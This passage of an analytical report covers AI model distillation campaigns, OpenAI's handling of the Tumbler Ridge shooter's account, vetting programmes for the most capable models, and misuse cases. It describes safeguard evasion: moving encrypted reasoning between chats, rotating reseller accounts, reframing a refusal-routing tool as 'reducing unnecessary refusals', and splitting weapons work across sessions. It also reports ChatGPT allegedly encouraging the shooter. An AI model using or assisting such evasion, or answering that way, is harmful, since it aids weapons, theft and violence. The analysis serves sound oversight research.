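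Anthropic also described campaigns by Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi. These and Alibaba's totalled about 190 million exchanges, counted over periods of two weeks to three months. Better detection may explain some of the increase since February, but the defences Anthropic announced then hadn't stopped distillation.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also found a way to make their traffic look more natural. According to Anthropic, they secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed Claude's answers back and saved exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. Real people had written these requests for their own purposes, so the requests presumably lacked the repetition that Anthropic had described in February. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. One of them, an engineer, unknowingly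 sent an American company working passwords and internal code from several Chinese companies.

SenseTime, another Chinese company, got some of its data without sending Claude any requests. It bought transcripts from vendors who had recorded people's conversations with Claude through other companies' applications. No monitor could have recognised those conversations as distillation, because the people having them weren't distilling anything.

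### The campaign against OpenAI

OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning and shows customers a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract the full reasoning. Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to write it out in plain text in another. They didn't break the encryption or enter a database. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek used a similar trick on Claude.

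The activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July there were 15,000 suspicious users, and OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation that day, four weeks after it began and a few days after the surge. OpenAI calls the early July activity the "earliest observed", but it may have noticed this activity at the time or found it later in its records.

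OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring. It also fixed the flaw that let users carry encrypted reasoning between conversations. The fix was probably the most useful step, because it applies to every account, including those OpenAI hasn't linked to the campaign. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so the operators weren't the only ones able to find it.

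OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it didn't know whether all of the activity was related. Its caution about the other users makes sense, since several groups could have learned the same technique from one another. OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot, and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

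The published figures show how differently these campaigns used their accounts:

| Campaign | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | Up to about 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
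| Moonshot, forwarding requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24–25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 days | 2 |

A limit of 500 exchanges a day might have forced Alibaba's operators to find more accounts, but it would not have affected someone who sent OpenAI two prompts a day.

### Why banning single accounts failed

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so companies there reach it through resellers. These resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and some use stolen API keys. They spread their customers' requests across the accounts. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

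One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests. An account might send a student's essay question followed by a small part of a distillation campaign. If Anthropic banned 100 of the 20,000, the network would lose 0.5% of its accounts until it opened new ones.

Larger bans had a similar problem. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba's operators were using, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The resellers have a business to protect, so they have reason to replace lost accounts even if one customer gives up.

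Bans can still make distillation harder or more expensive. If an account lasts one day instead of 30, a reseller needs 30 times as many accounts to provide the same service. But this matters only if opening an account takes significant money or effort, which is one reason for stricter checks at sign-up.

### Looking for linked accounts

CNAS sorts the clues a provider can use into four groups: what users ask for, who they claim to be, where they connect from, and how they behave over time. Suppose 400 accounts each send 20 requests a day. Some share a payment card, others share an internet address, and nearly all use the same unusual prompt and switch to a new model within the same hour. Each account looks ordinary, but the provider has good reason to treat their 8,000 daily requests as coming from one customer.

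Honest users' accounts can share these features too. Students may connect through one university network, a firm may pay for many employees' accounts with one card, and programmers copy prompts from the internet. A provider that links accounts too readily could ban a whole class because of one student.

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out an approach that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI now bans whole networks of accounts at once. The bans cover thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and their rate rose noticeably in the summer. Like Anthropic's totals, these figures don't show how many bans were mistaken or how much distillation continued.

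Anthropic also tries to identify the organisation behind a group of proxy accounts so it can act against them all at once. In February it announced stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It can now require proof of identity when an account appears to be reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

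Both companies have also tried to make the answers less useful for training. OpenAI trained copies of the same model on either full reasoning traces or the summaries and answers that customers see. The copies trained on full traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元. This is a good argument for hiding the traces, which a provider can do without guessing who is asking. But hiding them also prevents honest customers from checking exactly how a model reached its answer.

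Distillers look for gaps in these defences. One company tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's systems rejected most of them, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Zhipu gave up on copying Claude Fable's hacking skills because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

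### Sharing signals between providers

A company that splits its requests among several providers is harder to catch because each provider sees only part of the total. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, warned about this on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies deliberately spread their requests across providers and switched routes automatically when blocked.

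A single developer's model may be available from several providers. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the model's developer. This promise helps keep sensitive data such as hospital records private, but it can also prevent Anthropic from detecting customers who are copying the model.

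Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI shared information about its case with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. A provider can share a suspicious internet address without revealing anyone's conversations. But CNAS warns that the law and privacy commitments restrict the exchange of live signals, and an alert that arrives a week late may describe accounts a reseller has already replaced.

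The agencies also suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objected that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way to know. Anthropic's unannounced downgrades had the same problem, whereas customers who lose an account by mistake can at least appeal.

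### Accusations between competitors

Anthropic and the US agencies both accept distillation as a legitimate technique. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it. Elon Musk has testified in a California court that his company xAI trained Grok on OpenAI's models, and the agencies now list Grok among the targeted models.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the agencies' charges had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The accusations also concern false identities and stolen cards, which are hard to defend as standard practice.

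Anthropic and OpenAI have a stake in these accusations. They compete with the companies they accuse and support export controls that would make it harder for those companies to get advanced chips. American companies also trained their models on text scraped from the internet, and CyberScoop notes that some face copyright lawsuits over it. This makes them less sympathetic, but the evidence about fake accounts is no less likely to be true.

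As with the hacking cases, outsiders can't check most of that evidence. The agencies' support adds some weight, but they said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web pointed out that this doesn't mean the government directed them.

It is even harder to tell how much the companies gained. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't put in this effort if distillation weren't worthwhile. That is plausible, but with stolen cards and shared subscriptions, they may not have spent very much on it.

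## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: an account banned but not reported

A provider that finds a company copying its model can ban the accounts and fix the flaw they used. If it finds a person who may be planning to kill someone, a ban only stops that person from using the model. The police, relatives or doctors would then have to prevent the killing, and they may not know about the conversations unless the provider tells them.

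OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and after staff reviewed it, OpenAI banned the user in June 2025 without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in northern British Columbia. According to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026), she killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI later discovered that she had used a second account.

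### The decision in June 2025

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Reviewers concluded that the user had broken the usage policy, but they didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required before contacting the police.

Under this threshold, a user could lose their account for writing at length about wanting to kill people, but OpenAI wouldn't make a referral unless it also saw a believable plan for the near future. OpenAI publicly described the rule in similar terms, saying reviewers could report someone they judged to be an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*.

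The Wall Street Journal reported after the shooting that OpenAI employees had debated whether to alert the police, and that some had wanted to. O'Leary didn't mention a debate in her letter. Such a disagreement wouldn't by itself show that the decision not to alert the police was unreasonable, since people who review violent conversations probably disagree often.

The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that an attack wasn't imminent. Requiring a threat to be imminent before reporting it keeps the police away from many people who are only venting. It also rules out reporting someone who is still months from acting, when the police and others would have the most time to intervene.

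Outsiders can't properly judge the decision without knowing what the reviewers read. O'Leary didn't describe the messages or say how long the user had been sending them before the system flagged her. In November, Follman (2026) reported in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* that the chatbot had told her "You can still be twisted" and advised her to be clever about it. If so, the model also responded badly, and a referral would have dealt with only part of the problem.

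### How the shooter got back in

OpenAI already had a system for finding banned users who open new accounts, including people it had banned for violent activity, but it missed the shooter's second account. OpenAI found that account only after the shooter's name became public, and then passed it to the police. O'Leary didn't say when the shooter had opened the account or what she had used it for.

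Staff presumably searched for the name once they had it. The automated system may have depended on details that are easier to change, such as an email address or a device.

Because OpenAI didn't link the second account to the first, it also couldn't use its earlier review. A violent message is much more worrying from someone already banned for violence than from a new user. If a classifier had flagged the second account, a reviewer who didn't know about the first would have had to assess it from scratch.

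Referring the user to the police would have been a better safeguard than leaving her first account open and watching it, because the police would still have known who she was after she opened another account. Watching the open account would have kept the whole history in one place, but OpenAI would have continued to provide ChatGPT to someone it believed had broken its rules on violence, which would have been very hard to defend after an attack.

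Requiring identity documents from every ChatGPT user would make it harder for banned users to return, but hundreds of millions of people would have to hand them over so that OpenAI could recognise a small number of offenders. O'Leary instead promised better detection of returning users, with priority for those who pose the highest risk. This is a sensible place to start because OpenAI has presumably banned far fewer people for violence than for spam or fraud, so it can put more effort into detecting each of them.

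### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that under its revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account now. The main change is that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. Suppose a student writes for weeks about hating his classmates and asks which rifles are easiest to get, but never names a school or a date. A reviewer could have concluded under the old threshold that he had no plan, but can now refer him based on the whole pattern.

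Outside experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement also helped OpenAI refine the criteria. Outside mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases.

OpenAI confirmed in April that the risk still has to be "imminent and credible". It isn't obvious how an attack that was more than seven months away would meet that standard. OpenAI must now either be using "imminent" more loosely or be willing to accept weaker evidence that an attack is close. The published wording gives outsiders little idea of where the new threshold is.

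OpenAI's statement that it would refer this account today is also limited evidence that its new criteria work, because the company already knew how the case had ended. It is easy to write criteria that catch one known killer, but hard to do so without also sending the police to many harmless people. OpenAI could test this by applying the new criteria to everyone it banned for violence in June 2025 and publishing how many it would now refer.

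Such a review might also have been useful before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with the experts "several months ago" and had changed its referral protocol over the same period, so some of the changes may have been in place before 10 February. She didn't say whether OpenAI had re-examined accounts it had banned under the old threshold.

OpenAI made three other promises in the letter that affect detection or referral:

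- It would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, so that a referral reaches them quickly.
- It would periodically reassess how readily its automated systems flag possible violence.
- It would direct users in distress to local sources of help, such as helplines in their own country.

In October OpenAI announced milder measures to use before a ban or referral. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's also get an alert if OpenAI closes the teenager's account over violence. An alert to a parent is much less intrusive than a police visit, but it requires linked accounts and wouldn't cover an adult. The shooter was 18 by the time of the attack.

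### Whether a referral would have prevented the attack

Nobody has shown that reporting the account to police would have prevented the shooting. OpenAI would have had to reach the right police force, which would have had to identify the user, take the report seriously and find a lawful way to intervene. The effect of that intervention would then have had to last more than seven months. In its court filings, OpenAI points to the roles of local police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Those roles support its argument about where the case belongs, but the result of a referral would also have depended on these institutions.

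A well-known Californian case shows how a warning can fail. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained the man briefly and let him go. He killed her about two months later. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim, which may require more than calling the police.

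The uncertainty doesn't excuse failing to report the account, because police can combine a referral with information a provider can't see, such as previous visits to a home or a record of guns there. A report that looks inconclusive to OpenAI might alarm an officer who knows the family. Without a referral, police had no chance to connect what OpenAI knew with what they knew themselves.

### What the lawsuits allege

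In September 2026, 30 more plaintiffs, including teachers and students from the school, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Seven lawsuits from victims' families were already before a federal court in northern California, so the total rose to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced the province's own suit on 21 September (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*).

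OpenAI has admitted the basic sequence of events. The dispute is mostly about what it should have done.

| Statement | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account in June 2025 | OpenAI | Admitted |
| OpenAI made no referral at that time | OpenAI | Admitted |
| The shooter had a second account that OpenAI missed | OpenAI | Admitted |
| OpenAI's own safety team had recognised the shooter as a threat | The plaintiffs' lawyers | Allegation |
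| OpenAI was negligent because it didn't report the conversations | Families and survivors | Allegation |
| OpenAI failed in not notifying the authorities | British Columbia | Allegation |

The most important disputed fact is probably whether the safety team saw a threat. The plaintiffs have a much stronger case if staff thought the user was dangerous and managers overruled them than if everyone who read the messages thought the risk was low. Internal records could settle the question.

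The two sides had tried mediation first. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had walked away from it, which he called "inexcusable and disgraceful" (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

In September OpenAI asked the U.S. court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. According to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company argued that the witnesses and records are there and that local courts are best placed to judge local law and policy. This argument is reasonable for the shooting itself but weaker for the decision not to report the account, since OpenAI is headquartered in California and many of its records and witnesses are presumably there.

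British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating the case and ordered OpenAI to hand over documents. In October OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The request fits poorly with O'Leary's offer in February to be transparent about referrals, although a company can accept a court's authority and still object to a particular demand.

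Most recently, OpenAI asked the judge in California to throw out the suits and keep the chat records sealed. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reported on 19 November that the company wants conversations with AI to have the same protection under the US First Amendment as books and video games. That defence seems more relevant to what ChatGPT wrote to the shooter than to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. Sealing all the records would hide the best evidence of whether the reviewers made a reasonable decision, though there may be good reasons to keep some of them private, such as avoiding publicity that encourages imitators.

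### For and against telling the police

The plaintiffs argue for a duty close to the one that California courts impose on therapists. OpenAI had information about a dangerous person that the people in danger lacked, and it could have passed that information on with very little effort. Human reviewers at OpenAI had also read the automatically flagged material and thought it serious enough for a ban.

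The comparison with therapists is limited because a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while a reviewer at OpenAI has only a written record and no personal knowledge of the user. In the Tarasoff case, the patient also had a particular victim in mind. Some users who write about killing are novelists, and others are angry or frightened people who will never hurt anyone.

Attackers are rare, so even careful reviewers would refer many harmless people to the police if they set a low threshold. A mistaken referral can do much more damage than a blocked answer, especially if armed officers confront someone at home during a mental health crisis. Many people would still accept such mistakes if the police also found potential mass murderers.

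Referring users to the police may also discourage other people from telling ChatGPT about violent thoughts, including some it could have persuaded to get help. AI Dungeon's players protested in 2021 when they learned that staff might read their private stories, and the prospect of a police visit is more frightening. There is no good estimate of how many people this would affect.

Liability could also discourage monitoring. The plaintiffs can cite a flag, a review and a ban because OpenAI was looking for violence. A company that didn't monitor conversations would have no such records. If courts hold companies liable for dangers they found but not for dangers they never looked for, companies can reduce their legal risk by monitoring less.

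The record on child sexual abuse material suggests that this isn't inevitable. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, and they search for it even though the law doesn't require them to. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2026. But these cases are easier, because the material is illegal in itself. A company reporting possible violence has to predict what someone will do, and it can report someone harmless or fail to report someone dangerous.

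Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to monitor less by requiring a reasonable procedure for monitoring and referral, then judging companies by whether they followed it. A company that looked carefully and made an honest mistake would then be better off than one that hadn't looked. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, is a step in this direction. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for cases involving violence or self-harm, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of a Canadian AI safety organisation, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the government worked out the details. British Columbia's attorney general wanted the law quickly but thought it fell short of what the province had asked for, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill,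 despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this is fewer than one referral per million users. But in the whole first half of the year, governments sent OpenAI only 146 requests for the content of users' conversations and 28 emergency requests. The police may therefore learn about threats on ChatGPT mainly when OpenAI decides to tell them.

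The figure doesn't show whether the new criteria work. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no total for any earlier quarter, so readers can't tell whether referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI also didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned threats against particular people, or how many led to arrests or charges. It claimed its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as support.

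One concerned a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other described a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom the authorities accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was free again on 13 August, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. No court has established his guilt, which his lawyer denies.

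These dates put the arrest around 20 June. The referral must have come earlier, so OpenAI's most detailed example isn't one of the 200 it reported for the third quarter.

The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because investigators can't tell from the man's messages alone whether he or the chatbot introduced an idea. Some AI Dungeon players had already lost their accounts because of the same confusion. But a provider might not want to wait for certainty in a case like this one. If the accusation is true, a child was in danger, and OpenAI may have been the only outsider who knew.

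OpenAI has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with updates every six months. The first report will cover the second half of 2026 and include anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans for violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October announcement gave no figures for chats ended or accounts paused.

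OpenAI could produce the most useful figures by following up on cases. It could ask police forces how many referrals led to a real danger, though some might be unable to answer. It could also report how many people it banned for violence without referring them to police, and how many of those it later caught using another account. The Tumbler Ridge shooter belonged to both groups, so a count of referrals would have left her out.

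## Approval in advance for the most capable models

OpenAI can refer a user to the police only after the user has written something alarming. OpenAI and Anthropic have also gone back to vetting customers before giving them access to the capabilities the two companies consider most dangerous. OpenAI had stopped reviewing GPT-3 applications four years earlier. The two companies now look mainly at who the customer is, and most customers never have to apply.

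### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI took a first step in April 2025 with organisation verification, which can require a government ID before a customer gets access to certain models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected the check to help OpenAI block malicious developers. But because OpenAI was verifying organisations and not individual users, as an analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025) pointed out, it still didn't know which person was using a model.

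In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security researchers who need capabilities that it withholds from ordinary accounts. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the programme started with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must show a government ID and, since 1 September, sign in with a passkey stored on a physical device. Members who don't use such a passkey can still use ChatGPT but lose the extra access. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access and divides it into Blue and Red tiers.

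Companies applying on behalf of their teams must give OpenAI the organisation's identity, a contact person and an explanation of how they plan to use the access, and must accept additional terms. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, one of the programme's models, to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) so that the two government bodies could test its safeguards.

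### One Claude model under two names

Anthropic began with a much tighter restriction. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, and gave it only to selected partners through Project Glasswing. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary because the industry needed time to prepare. The project started with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

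On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two versions (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, but if its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of these safeguards lifted, and only a small group of approved organisations could use it.

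Three days later, Anthropic suspended both versions because of a US export control directive. It restored public access to Fable on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The current versions, which date from 9 November, keep the same division, and organisations can apply for Mythos through a Cyber or a Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

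This arrangement is better for most customers than a review of every product. A company that uses Claude to write invoices gets nearly the full model without filling in a form, while a company whose business is breaking into networks has to show that it has permission.

### What security testers have to prove

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules for security work since October 2026:

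| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

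An individual needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and how they will use Claude.

Red Team Access also requires evidence of experience. An established testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one must have existed for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide a test report, work contract or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. OpenAI's 2020 form asked for a LinkedIn profile and no certificate. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together.

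This evidence helps Anthropic tell testers from thieves even when their requests look identical. Because misuse should be rare among approved testers, Anthropic can relax the classifiers for them. It can be stricter with everyone else because honest testers can seek approval to get their work done.

Certificates don't show that a particular test is legal. Anthropic asks an in-house team only to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. An approved tester who attacks a former employer might look like any other tester at work.

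### How this differs from the review of 2020

| | OpenAI's production review, 2020 | OpenAI's Daybreak Access, 2026 | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a customer needs it | To launch any GPT-3 application | For security capabilities closed to ordinary accounts | For security work that Claude's safeguards block |
| What the provider vets | The application | The person or organisation, and an organisation's planned use | The person or organisation, its work, and each service it offers customers |
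| Main evidence | A form and short videos | ID checks, or a company's form and attestations | ID or registration, plus proof of experience for Red Team Access |
| Controls after approval | Quotas and monitoring of traffic | Account-security checks | Stored traffic, limits on users, short-lived keys |

Approval for Anthropic's programme covers a company's own security work by default, and the company needs separate approval for each service it offers to customers. It can apply for services in which its staff use Claude and send customers finished reports, and for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI also objected to open-ended apps in 2020, when it was worried about spam and propaganda.

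Anthropic also focuses much more on stolen access than OpenAI did then. Approved accounts can use a less restricted model, which makes them more attractive to thieves than ordinary accounts. Defense Access now requires customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it won't allow long-lived keys. Under the seven-day rule, the criminals who used a stolen Claude key for three weeks to attack other organisations would have had to steal a new one at least twice.

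Approved users are still monitored, and models still refuse some of their requests. Anthropic, for example, prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data in all three tiers, and it can withdraw access at any time. Participants must also let it retain their data, although some customers are exempt.

### Why Fable and Mythos are missing from the misuse record

Anthropic published its report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic stated that only one case involved Fable or Mythos-class models, a distillation case in which Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up. The scarcity of such cases could mean that the restrictions worked, that Anthropic hadn't yet found the misuse, or that few people had used these models for long enough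 to produce a case.

There is some good evidence that the safeguards worked. Zhipu switched to models with safeguards it considered weaker. A bird flu researcher whose work Anthropic considered dangerous used only Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic attributes this to the classifiers on the stronger ones. Before launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours attacking Fable's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. But AISI had made progress towards one in a short test.

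The classifiers also make the statement harder to interpret. If a criminal asked Fable to attack a company and the classifier caught the request, Opus would answer. Anthropic doesn't say whether it would count this as misuse of Fable or of Opus. If it counts only the model that answered, the report could list some attempts to misuse Fable as misuse of Opus. The safeguards would still have partly worked in those cases, since the criminal would have received weaker help, but criminals would have tried to misuse Fable.

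Anthropic may also have missed cases. Its report on cyber operations says it "found" no malicious activity on these models, but a provider can only report the misuse it detects. Some earlier campaigns ran for a long time before Anthropic exposed them, including one against Vietnamese targets that lasted nine months. If a similar campaign had started on Fable in July, a report published in September would probably not have included it.

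The short time Fable was available could explain the result by itself. Fable was public for about 65 of the 274 days the report covers, or just under a quarter. It cost twice as much as Opus, and the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that its adoption was relatively low. Mythos had far fewer users, and Anthropic had chosen them.

An example with invented numbers shows why the amount of use matters. Suppose investigators find one case worth reporting in every 10 million sessions, whichever model people use. If Fable had 5 million sessions, they would expect to find half a case. The chance of finding none, assuming the cases are independent, is

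e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%

They would probably find nothing even if Fable's safeguards were no better than those on Opus. With 50 million sessions they would expect five cases, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1%. Outsiders can't do this calculation for the real models because Anthropic hasn't published the number of sessions or detected cases for each one.

Those two numbers would help most, but Anthropic could also publish how long each case of misuse lasted before the company noticed it. If it usually notices within two weeks, it should have found most of the misuse from July by September. If it usually takes six months, finding no cases by then is very weak evidence that there was no misuse.

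Anthropic could estimate how much misuse it misses by paying testers to misuse Fable secretly among ordinary customers and counting how many its investigators catch. It could also report how many accounts repeatedly triggered Fable's classifiers and how many of those it later banned. Many attempts with little success would suggest that the safeguards were working, while few attempts would suggest that criminals were using something else. The simplest check is to review July and August again in a year and publish any cases that have surfaced since.

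The evidence so far shows that safeguards drove some determined users away from Fable, but not that its misuse was rare. The absence of Mythos cases is even less informative about safeguards, because a few hundred hand-picked organisations would probably have produced few cases under any rules.

### Biological research behind false accounts

The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. All five cases involved people in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, or intermediaries who hid their customers' locations.

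In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer then built a system that identified biology questions Claude would refuse and sent them to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals.

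The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic judged that the models had provided mostly clerical help and that the project was at a very early stage. In another case, a customer of a reseller used the much more capable Opus 5 to write a complete grant application in about an hour, about a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifier didn't intervene because the application focused on weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

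The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical goals. Anthropic had designed its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, not to judge new research by experts, so it let most of this work through. One of the researchers told Claude to keep progress reports vague about which substances were involved. Anthropic banned both for using Claude from an unsupported region, which is much easier to establish than dangerous intent.

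Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity connected to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that a classifier can't determine an expert's intentions, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

That conclusion follows fairly well from the toxin cases, where the text of the requests didn't settle the question. But a trusted-user programme would have had difficulty screening some of these people too. They were working scientists at real institutions, and several had state support, so a reviewer who only checked credentials might have approved them. The reviewer would also have to decide which institutions and projects to trust, and it isn't obvious that a provider should make that decision alone.

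### Rockets, drones and procurement

Anthropic described six cases involving conventional weapons, of which three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude to develop software for a guided rocket. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but it hid the software's purpose and divided the work between sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

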